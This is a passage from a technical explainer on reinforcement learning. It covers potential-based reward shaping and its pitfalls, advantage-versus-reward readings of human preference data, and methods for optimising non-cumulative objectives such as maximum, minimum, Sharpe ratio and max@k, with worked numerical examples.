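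Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this kind of bonus on agents trained with PPO in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They used two 9-by-9 grids, one crossed by a wall and the other by a strip of lava, each with a single opening. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only a small area around themselves. In one version, they also received a bonus whenever their straight-line distance to the goal fell, with no penalty when it rose. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned its task. Their preferred actions formed a loop in nearly every test episode, and the bonuses totaled 11.0 to 11.5 points in an episode that ran out of time.

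### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known faults of this kind to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. Their remedy is to choose a potential Φ(s) for every state and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. The theorem says that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

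The proof is a telescoping sum. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same power of γ. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the task never ends and the potential stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions cannot affect. The same holds from any later state, so every action value in state s falls by Φ(s), and the actions available there keep their order.

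In the two-place example, let the far place have a potential of 1, the near place 2 and the goal 0.

| Move | One-sided bonus | Shaping reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 1 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 |
| Near to far | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 |
| Near to goal | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The shaping rewards for going straight to the goal total 0.98 − 0.99 × 2 = −1. One lap between the two places gives 0.98 − 0.99 × 1.01 = −0.0199, and repeating the lap forever gives a total of −0.0199/(1 − 0.99²) = −1. Both totals equal the negative of the starting potential. The discounted reward for reaching the goal is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the return is 8.9 for going there and −1 for circling.

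The cancellation holds for every path, so it also applies to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to their own agents, though a small error remains when the time limit cuts an episode off.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states a converse: any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A short construction shows why. Take any shaping reward F and define Φ(s) as minus the payment for going from s straight to the end. If F does not have the potential form, some move from s to s′ pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + e, where e is not zero. An agent that goes from s through s′ to the end then collects

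γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + e − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s) + e

An agent that goes directly to the end receives a shaping reward of −Φ(s). The two agents' shaping rewards differ by e, although both agents start and finish in the same states. If e is positive and the task's own rewards favour the direct route by e/2, the shaping reward reverses the choice. If e is negative, the same reversal happens when the task's own rewards favour the indirect route by |e|/2.

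The converse applies to a designer who must be safe in every environment, but in a particular environment other additions can be harmless. At γ = 0.9, for example, the one-sided bonus in the two-place task gives 5.26 for circling and 10.9 for going to the goal, so the agent still goes to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

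### A head start for the value estimates

Wiewiora found in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that an agent can get the same help from its initial action values as from shaping rewards. Suppose two agents receive the task's rewards. One starts with all its action values at zero and also receives shaping rewards, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts each action value in state s at the potential Φ(s). If both have the same experience, they make the same updates throughout.

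The temporal-difference error of the shaped agent is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the action value of the same state gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of the other agent, whose estimates are higher by Φ. Both agents therefore correct their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between the estimates stays at Φ. In the two-place task, the first move from far to near gives the shaped agent an error of 0.98. The other agent receives no reward for the move, but it starts with estimates of 1 and 2, so its error is also 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. If the agents choose actions by comparing values within a state, they also behave identically.

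Shaping therefore gives an agent a first guess at the values. The best guess is the true value of each state under an optimal policy, V*, because the agent then has nothing left to learn about which states are good. With a neural network, shaping is easier than setting the starting values directly, because the network has no table of values for a designer to fill in.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching result for policy-gradient methods, where shaping has the same effect as subtracting Φ(s) from the action values. This leaves the expected update unchanged but can reduce its noise. Many of these methods already subtract a learned estimate of the state's value. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if this estimate has fully adjusted to the shaping reward, the temporal-difference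 errors are exactly the same as without shaping. A potential can therefore help such an agent only while its value estimates are still poor.

Canonaco and colleagues obtained potentials by solving a simplified version of each task. For a grid with eight rooms, they treated each room as a single state, calculated the value of being in each one, and used those values as the potential. They also simplified three Atari games, and with the resulting potentials, a simple network played about as well as the convolutional networks that researchers normally use.

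### Leaving out the discount factor

A designer may be tempted to reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In a discounted task this is the correct shaping reward plus an extra payment:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1−γ)Φ(s′)

The agent receives the extra reward at every step it spends in a state with a high potential, as the identity linking levels and changes suggests. Suppose the state next to a goal has a potential of 20, the goal is worth 10 points and γ is 0.99. If the shaping reward is the plain change in potential, entering the goal earns 10 − 20 = −10 and standing still earns 0, so the agent waits outside forever. With the correct formula, standing still earns −0.01 × 20 = −0.2 per step, a discounted total of −20. Entering the goal still earns −10, so the agent does better by entering.

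The plain change in potential is correct when the agent does not discount, because the γ in the shaping reward must match the γ in the return. The opposite mismatch occurs when the formula includes γ but someone adds up the rewards without discounting. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, the potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, so an agent that stood still at the start received 0.01 points per step, or 3.24 points over a full episode of 324 steps. In a successful episode of 20 steps, the part of the shaping reward that comes from γ adds up to about 0.1. The discounted return is unaffected, but a plot of undiscounted training rewards could make the agent that stands still look better.

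### The potential at the end of an episode

The term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return if the final state has a nonzero potential. Suppose an agent can leave a building through either of two doors, each five steps away. The first door is worth 10 points and the second is worth 8. At γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 6.56 and 5.25. If the designer gives the second door a potential of 4 and the first a potential of 0, the second door's return rises by 0.9⁵ × 4 = 2.36 to 7.61 (ignoring the starting potential, which affects both equally). The agent then chooses the second door, even though the first has the higher reward. Marek Grześ identified this problem in 2017. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state fixes it.

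Sources disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts an episode off. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say it must also be zero in this case, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential. The right choice depends on the learner. If it bootstraps, its estimate for the last state is already lower by Φ(s_T), so the shaping reward must contain γΦ(s_T) to cancel the difference. If it adds up only the rewards it received, nothing cancels that term, so the potential should be zero.

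A long enough episode also makes the leftover term harmless. Canonaco and colleagues prove that the optimal policy survives if the number of steps exceeds

log(gap / (Φ_max + r_max/(1−γ))) / log γ

Here the gap is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, and Φ_max and r_max are the largest potential and reward. With a gap of 1, Φ_max = 100, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this requires 528 steps. They show that, in tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal, shaping also preserves the order of all policies that reach it within the time limit.

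If the final potential is set to zero and the other potentials are negative, a step from state s into any terminal state earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive even if the terminal state is a pool of lava. With the straight-line potential in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, an agent halfway to the goal receives about 0.5 points for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over the whole episode either way, so lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet. With the wider of two fields of view, the share of episodes ending in lava during the first 500,000 training steps was 22.5 per cent without shaping, 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential and 28.9 per cent with a potential based on the shortest safe path. The straight-line figure is probably also higher because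 the straight line to the goal often runs through the lava.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the shaping reward by (1−γ)c on ordinary steps and by c on the last step. These changes lower the return of every completed episode by c, regardless of its length. By contrast, adding a constant to every reward can favour long or short episodes, because no adjustment on the last step offsets the effect of episode length.

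The constant still affects how quickly the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko look at the first time an agent tries an action, when all its estimates still have the same starting value, Q_init. The estimate for that action rises if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1−γ)Q_init

and falls if the left side is smaller. Ideally, it would rise after a step towards the goal and fall after a step away, so that the agent repeats good moves as soon as it finds them. But suppose each step costs 1 point and the estimates start at zero. If the shaping rewards are all smaller than 1, every action lowers its own estimate, and the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried, even after a good move. Müller and Kudenko correct this by shifting the potential so that each ordinary step earns an extra (1−γ)Q_init − r. In this example the extra is 1 point, which at γ = 0.95 means lowering every non-terminal potential by 20.

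Müller and Kudenko tested the idea with Q-learning on a grid, using the distance to the goal as the potential. When only the goal gave a reward, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and only the constant that matched each estimate led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, some runs with the matching constant reached the goal very quickly, but others never did. Lowering the potentials by 20 also adds about 20 points to any step that ends an episode. They set the potential to zero at the time limit too, so steps that ran out of time got this bonus, and some agents kept returning to the place where time had once run out.

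They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step. The potential was the car's speed. An extra of 1 point per step, as the formula recommends, gave the best policies. Only that setting and the one with no extra solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where each step without a fall earns 1 point, shaped agents with no extra or a negative one learned faster than an agent without shaping. With a positive extra, the agent hardly balanced the pole. A positive extra requires large negative potentials, so each fall brings a large immediate reward, which probably explains the failure.

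Even the ideal potential, V*, can fail if the agent's starting estimates are wrong. With V*, the shaped reward is exactly zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not find the best route within 100,000 steps. An agent that started at zero found it quickly but took much longer to become consistent, because untried actions looked as good as the best one. Müller and Kudenko report that starting at 0.01 solved this problem because it was pessimistic about the best actions. That explanation fits −0.01 better, since the best actions earn zero and a pessimistic estimate would be lower.

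The constant cannot correct every small step. If potentials are positive, a rise smaller than Φ(s)(1−γ)/γ gives a negative shaping reward. On a 25-by-25 grid with a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1, each step towards the goal adds 1/48. At γ = 0.95, these steps earn a negative shaping reward once the potential passes about 0.40. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by using 32^Φ as the potential, which grows exponentially. Each step towards the goal then multiplies the potential by 1.075, and since 0.95 × 1.075 is more than 1, the shaping reward is positive for every such step.

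### Does safe shaping speed up learning?

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not how quickly an agent finds it. To measure learning speed, Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran 160 training runs of 3 million steps each. They used ten runs per condition and fixed the main comparisons in advance. Agents saw either a 7-by-7 or a 5-by-5 area, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest path around the obstacles. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher figure.

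| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grids, where agents without shaping soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening. With the wider view, 88 per cent of these agents' time-outs came before they had crossed the line of lava. The shortest path leads through the opening, which a straight line to the goal may miss. The potential's advantage over no shaping was clear with the smaller view (p = 0.007) but borderline with the wider one (p = 0.0499).

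On the wall grid, shaping had little room to help and sometimes did harm. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning slightly but reliably (p = 0.002). Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and went round in loops, while all ten without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause, so they ran ten more agents with a shifted potential that turned it into a penalty. Two of those also failed, so that reward cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest, but did not test, that an agent with a narrow view may be unable to learn the adjusted values because the potential depends on its position on a map it cannot see.

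*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that potential-based rewards sped up a simulated humanoid robot's learning only marginally more than ordinary shaping rewards did. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale, so they need less tuning.

### Bonuses that do not come from a potential

Some useful advice is hard to express as a potential. A designer may know that moving right or down is usually good without having a number for every square. One method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns a potential for each state and action while the agent trains, starting from zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method can change the best policy, contrary to the original claim. The telescoping sum subtracts the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), which may no longer be zero and can differ between actions, so it can change which action looks best.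 When they corrected the error, good advice no longer made the agent learn faster.

Policy-invariant explicit shaping adds advice directly to the agent's choice of action and gradually reduces the advice's weight to zero. The agent then finishes its training on the original task.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this and other safe methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Agents in such games are usually given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (RND) calculates this bonus from a network's prediction errors. The bonus helps the agent explore, but it can also lead the agent to seek danger for its own sake.

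One safe method gives the bonuses during the game and subtracts them all at the last step. To cancel a bonus from the start of the game, the amount subtracted must be larger than the bonus by a factor of 1/γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 23,000 for a game of 1,000 steps. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but still significantly worse than never subtracting it. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training gave good early scores, which fell as the bonus disappeared.

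Forbes and colleagues' method changes the bonus only when it would alter which actions the agent should prefer. It keeps separate estimates of the task's rewards and the bonuses, and compares them. A version that introduces these corrections gradually scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each), but this result comes from one game. The guarantee that the agent's preferred actions stay the same also depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent does not have early in training. They also prove that some safe shaping rewards can depend on the agent's actions in ways that no potential allows.

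*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares twelve families of rewards that change during training. How the speed of these changes affects the stability of learning is an open problem, according to the paper.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Potentials also help to explain what a program learns when people choose between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The program looks for a function g that gives each step a score, and assumes that people choose clip A over clip B with probability

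1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B)))

where g(A) and g(B) are the total scores of the two clips. Under the partial-return model, the score of a step is its reward. Under the regret model, it is the optimal advantage A*(s, a), which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action has an advantage of zero and all the others are negative.

Suppose a walker loses 1 point per time step until it reaches a goal. In one clip, it starts 10 steps away and walks 3 steps towards the goal. In another, it starts 4 steps away and stands still for 3 time steps. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 95 per cent of the time, because the walker makes no mistakes in it but wastes 3 time steps in the second, for a total advantage of −3.

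The models also differ in how they account for luck. In the four-room game, two players enter the vault and one wins the coin toss. The winner's clip scores 10 points higher under partial return, but the clips score the same under the regret model because both players made the same good decision.

Knox and colleagues compared the two models on choices made by real people, and the regret model fit those choices better. They also found that the change in state value over a clip carries information about people's preferences that the clip's total reward does not fully capture. In the walker example, this change is 3 for the first clip and 0 for the second. The researchers left tests with deep learning to later work.

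### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most programs assume that people's choices follow partial return, and treat the function they learn as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the case where the choices follow regret instead. The program still fits the same formula to the same choices, but the function that explains them is now the optimal advantage.

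This mistake is less harmful than it sounds. By definition,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = E[ r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) ]

The expression in brackets is the original reward plus a shaping reward with Φ = V*. An exact optimal advantage is therefore, on average, a potential-based shaped reward, and using it as a reward preserves the optimal policies. It is also very easy to learn from. In the four-room game at γ = 0.9, going on has an advantage of zero in every room, while quitting has an advantage of −4.745 in the gatehouse, −3.05 at the bridge, −4.5 in the corridor and −5 in the vault, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly every time. This may explain the puzzle that motivated the paper, which is why programs that assume partial return work well in practice even though partial return describes people poorly. The credit for each token of a language model's answer, V(s_{t+1})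 − V(s_t), has the same form, as do differences between the step scores of a process reward model.

A learned advantage is only an estimate, though, and equal-length clips do not determine its overall level. For example, the car can reach a goal worth 10 points in 20 steps or drive into a ditch, for −5 points, in 2 steps. Without discounting or step costs, every move that keeps the goal within reach has an advantage of zero, and driving into the ditch has an advantage of −15. A constant error in the learned scores acts as a bonus or cost per step. If all the scores are 0.1 too high, the car circles and never finishes, and if they are all 1 too low, it drives into the ditch. A fitted network also makes different errors in different states, and a single loop with a positive total can trap the agent. As with learned rewards, clips that continue past the end of the episode help set the level.

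The designer can avoid both problems by using the learned function as an advantage. The agent then takes the action with the highest score in each state and does not add up scores over time. A constant error affects all actions equally, so it does not change which action the agent chooses.

An advantage also depends on the environment in which people judged the clips. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and a locked door blocks the shortest way out. Pushing the door wastes a step, so its advantage is −1, while each step of the long way round has an advantage of zero. If someone later unlocks the door, a robot trained on the original reward can learn to use it, but one trained on the old advantage will still take the long way round because pushing the door still scores −1.

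## Objectives that are not sums

Shaping helps an agent earn a larger sum of rewards, but some goals are not sums. A chemist who uses an agent to propose molecules cares about the best one it finds. The rate of a data connection depends on its slowest link. Some methods for training language models score a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains.

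Suppose four policies each produce three scores, one per step:

| Policy | Scores | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 3, 3, 9 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 1.77 |
| C | 1, 8, 8 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1.72 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.95 |

A different policy ranks first under each measure. If the agent receives each score as its reward, it learns policy C, even if the designer wanted the best maximum, minimum or ratio.

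### Rewarding the change in the objective

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general way to turn such a goal into a sum. Let z_t be the score at step t, and let f be the function of the scores that the designer wants to maximise. The agent receives

r_t = f(z_0, …, z_t) − f(z_0, …, z_{t−1})

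where f is zero before the first score. These rewards telescope to the value of f for the whole episode, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises the expected sum also maximises the expected value of f. The two are equal for every policy, not just the best one.

Such a reward can depend on the whole history, as Bowling and colleagues noted, but many functions need only a few numbers from the past, and the designer can add those numbers to the state. For the maximum, the agent needs only the best score so far, h_t. After the first step, its reward is

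max(0, z_t − h_t)

With scores of 3, 1, 7 and 5, it receives rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 0, which add up to 7. For the minimum, h_t is the worst score so far and the reward is min(0, z_t − h_t). The same scores give rewards of 3, −2, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

In both cases, the first reward is the first score itself. If the worst score instead starts at zero and all scores are positive, the agent gets a reward of zero at every step, because no score ever falls below the starting value.

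The Sharpe ratio can be computed from three numbers: the mean gain so far, the mean of the squared gains and the number of steps. Suppose the first two gains are 1 and 3 per cent. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the ratio is 2. If the third gain is 2 per cent, the ratio rises to 2.45 and the agent receives the change, 0.45, as its reward. If the third gain is 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.84 and the reward is −0.16. The larger gain produces a negative reward because the Sharpe ratio counts any deviation from the mean as risk, even a profitable one. The designer also has to choose a value for the ratio after the first step, since the standard deviation of a single gain is zero.

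Products and averages also need only a fixed amount of memory. For any other function, the agent can store the full list of past scores, but its state then grows with every step.

### Why the agent needs the memory

Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a two-step game in which the goal is to maximise the expected value of the lower of two scores. The first score is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that scores 0 and a risky one that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

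| First score | Expected minimum, safe action | Expected minimum, risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

After a first score of 1, the safe action would lower the minimum to 0, while the risky action gives an expected minimum of 0.7, so the agent should choose the risky one. After −1, a good second score can't raise the minimum, so the agent should choose the safe action. This policy has an expected minimum of (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15.

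An agent that doesn't remember the first score must treat both cases alike. Always playing safe gives −0.5 and always taking the risk gives −0.2. Choosing at random gives a value in between.

### Landings, portfolios and searches

Nägele and colleagues tested the conversion on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in a random wind. The agent received the usual rewards for a safe landing and low engine use, minus a constant c times its top speed. With the conversion, it was penalized for speed only when it exceeded its previous top speed. A second agent received a penalty of c times the square of its speed at every step. The researchers trained five agents of each kind for several values of c. The agents penalized for top speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between the usual rewards and top speed.

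The comparison favours the first agent because it was trained specifically to reduce top speed. Using a higher power of speed would put more weight on the fastest moments and might narrow the gap.

In the portfolio experiment, the agent divided its money each day among 11 sector indices of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. For each of ten overlapping periods, the researchers trained agents on five years of prices, evaluated them on the following year and tested the best one on the year after that. The other agents received the differential Sharpe ratio, an approximation from earlier work designed to be summed.

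| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact ratio | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 | 10.51 |
| Evaluation years | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Test years | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The agent that maximised the exact ratio did clearly better in training, but the differences in the evaluation and test years were not significant. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Both agents lost more than nine tenths of their training score in the test years, so poor generalisation affected their results far more than the version of the ratio they maximised.

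The conversion was more useful in searches where an agent changes an object step by step to lower its cost, and only the best version counts. If the agent is rewarded for every change in cost, its total reward depends on the final version, so it must learn when to stop. It also receives a negative reward whenever it makes the object temporarily worse. Rewarding the agent only for beating its previous best avoids both problems. The agent then needs to remember only one number, the gap between the current cost and the lowest cost so far.

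Nägele and colleagues compared the two rewards by training agents to simplify ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes. The agent rewarded for the final version needed about twice as many training steps to reach the highest performance as the agent rewarded for the best version. They also compared average performance over all of training on ten tasks from quantum error correction. The two rewards did about equally well in the five tasks of finding new codes. In the other five, where the agent had to prepare a given quantum state, rewarding the best version raised the average by 3 to 62 per cent.

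The method learned slowly at first when episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, possibly because an untrained agent mostly raises the cost and so receives zero reward for nearly the whole episode. Nägele and colleagues suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training.

### Changing the Bellman equation instead

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes how the agent combines them. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replace the addition in the Q-learning update with another operation, g:

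Q(s, a) ← g(r, γ max Q(s′, ·))

For a network route, g is the minimum. If a link carries 5 units per second and the best route onward carries 8, the whole route carries 5. The agent doesn't need to remember the earlier links, because a faster route onward never makes the whole route slower.

Cui and Yu prove that the updates settle on a single set of values if the output of g never changes by more than its second input does. The minimum and maximum both meet this condition. Cui and Yu used the minimum for pole balancing, the Atari game Breakout and two routing problems. On a wireless network, the method learned noticeably faster and more steadily than earlier work that waited for complete returns.

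However, settling on a single set of values does not guarantee the best policy when outcomes are random. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which the agent wants the highest expected maximum reward. It first receives 6 points and then chooses between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives 12 or 0 and the second gives 9 or 7. Since the agent already has 6, the expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 with the first gamble and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 with the second. The simple recursion averages each gamble before comparing it with the 6 points. This gives max(6, 6) = 6 for the first and max(6, 8) = 8 for the second, so the agent wrongly chooses the second.

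The same happens in the two-step game. Nägele and colleagues calculate that an agent using Cui and Yu's update always plays safe and gets −0.5. Part of this loss comes from giving the end of the game a value of zero, which counts as a possible minimum. If that value were infinite, it could never be the minimum. The agent would then compare the average second scores of 0 and 0.7, always take the risk and get −0.2, which is still worse than −0.15.

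Veviurko and colleagues solve the problem for the maximum by adding the best reward so far, y, to the state. The value of a state is then the expected maximum of y and all the discounted rewards still to come:

v(s, y) = γ E[ max(y′, v(s′, y′)) ], where y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the old best reward comparable with later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a best reward of 6 becomes 6.67 at the next step, because a new reward would have to be at least that large to be worth 6 after discounting. The outer maximum rules out a false solution in which every value is zero. Rewards must not be negative, but a designer can ensure this by adding a constant. Under this objective, the added constant does not favour long or short episodes if γ is 1.

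The experiments used mazes where a ball had to reach a goal. Some versions gave rewards only in every second, third or fourth cell along the way, with larger rewards closer to the goal. Agents trained on the maximum learned all of these versions, while agents trained on the sum often learned a poorer policy as the rewards became sparser. When random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, the version with y in the state still solved the maze, but the simple recursion gave very inconsistent results.

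Veviurko and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push or slide a puck to a target, with a reward based on the distance between them. The standard algorithm failed completely at both tasks, while the version that maximised the best reward learned both. They counted an episode as a success if the puck reached the target at any time, which suits a maximum. A maximum would be the wrong objective if the puck had to stay on the target, because keeping it there doesn't increase the maximum.

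### Which objectives allow a recursion

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the recursive approach to objectives that need more than one number. It covers any objective that a program can calculate by updating a fixed set of statistics one reward at a time and then converting them into a result. For the mean, the statistics are the number of rewards and their sum. If two future rewards add up to 6 and the current reward is 3, the count becomes 3 and the sum becomes 9, so the mean is 3.

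The minimum, maximum, range, variance, Sharpe ratio and k-th largest reward can each be calculated exactly from a fixed set of statistics. The median cannot, and neither can the semivariance, which measures only the spread below the mean.

An agent cannot always use an objective to choose actions, even if the objective can be calculated this way. Suppose an agent that maximizes its mean reward per step has just received 10 points. It can receive 4 and stop, or receive 5 twice and stop. The second option has the higher mean over future rewards, 5 against 4, but the first has the higher mean over the whole episode, 14/2 = 7 against 20/3 ≈ 6.67. The optimality equation of Tang and colleagues assumes that one policy is best from every state, and no such policy exists in this example. The increment method handles the example correctly because the agent has access to the sum and number of its past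 rewards.

Tang and colleagues trained agents with five objectives on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls:

- With the discounted sum, the agent landed smoothly.
- With the discounted maximum, it used its engines aggressively and risked a hard landing.
- With the minimum, it descended cautiously.
- With the discounted sum plus the discounted maximum, it behaved much as it did with the sum alone.
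- With the discounted sum minus the variance, it stayed in the air until the mission ended.

The last agent avoided landing because success brings a large reward and failure a large penalty, and both increase the variance. The designer presumably wanted a steadier landing, but when variance is the measure, even the reward for success counts as a disturbance.

They also repeated the portfolio experiment with five training runs per method. The average Sharpe ratio in the test period was 1.12 with their method, 0.48 with increments and 0.29 with the differential ratio. The standard deviations across runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22. The first two averages differ by 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.54, so the result does not establish which of those two methods is better.

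### Increments or a new recursion?

The increment method works for any function of the scores and with any standard algorithm, since the designer only changes the rewards and the state. A new recursion requires changing the algorithm and only works for objectives with a suitable structure. Its advantage is a smaller state in deterministic tasks, where the minimum and maximum need no memory. This advantage disappears in random environments. Tang and colleagues let the agent learn the whole distribution of future results instead of an average, which is enough to evaluate a fixed policy correctly. But the agent in the two-step game must act differently after different first scores, so it still has to remember the first score. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of random environments to later work.

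Even in deterministic tasks, the extra memory may be only a small disadvantage. Nägele and colleagues compared their increment method with Cui and Yu's method on 30 small grids where the goal was to maximise the lowest reward along a path. Both learned at about the same speed, and the increment method reached slightly better final results on average.

Discounting causes errors in both approaches. With γ below 1, the increments no longer add up to f, as with the changes in the tank's level. The error is especially serious for a minimum, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a late drop. If a policy starts with a score of 10 and falls to 2 after 50 steps, its discounted increments at γ = 0.99 add up to 10 − 8 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 5.16. The agent would prefer it to a policy that scores 5 throughout.

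In a recursion, the discount factor changes the objective. The discounted minimum is the smallest of r_0, γr_1, γ²r_2, …, so later rewards are treated as smaller than they are. At γ = 0.9, a route with four links that each carry 10 units has a discounted minimum of 7.29, so the agent would instead choose a single link that carries only 8. Discounting a maximum favours finding a good result early, which may be what the designer wants.

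In tasks that always end, the simplest solution is to set γ to 1, as Nägele and colleagues do in their analysis. If the algorithm needs a lower γ, the designer can divide the increment at step t by γ^t so that the discounted rewards add up to f again. But at γ = 0.99 this multiplies the increment at step 500 by about 152, which makes the returns noisy. The agent also has to know the step number.

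### Keeping the total so far in the state

Some objectives depend on the return but not on its average. For example, a designer may want to maximise the probability that an agent finishes with at least 10 points. Suppose the agent has one choice left, between 3 points for certain and a coin toss for 8 points or none. If it has 7 points so far, it should take the 3, but if it has 4, only the coin toss can get it to 10. The agent can't make this choice correctly unless its state includes its running total. The increment method then gives it a reward of 1 when the total reaches 10 and a reward of −1 if the total later falls below 10.

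*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls such an accumulated quantity the agent's stock. It proves that calculating return distributions step by step can solve more kinds of problems when the state includes the stock.

An agent also needs memory when it has several attempts and only the best one counts, as when a language model tries to prove a theorem or write a program. Researchers call this objective max@k. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two attempts. A safe action earns half a point but fails with a small probability ε, and a risky action earns 1 point with probability 1/4. If the agent must plan both attempts in advance, it should use each action once. With ε = 0.1, its expected best result is 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875. If it can see the first result before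 choosing again, it does better by starting with the safe action, then taking the risky one if the first attempt succeeded and repeating the safe one if it failed. Its expected best result is then 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075.

Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to know only its current state, its place in the sequence, the best return from earlier attempts and the total reward so far in the current one. They construct problems in which, with many attempts, using this information raises the expected best return by about 24 per cent over any policy that ignores earlier results. Finding an exactly optimal policy is computationally hard even when the agent knows the environment, but finding a nearly optimal one takes polynomial time.

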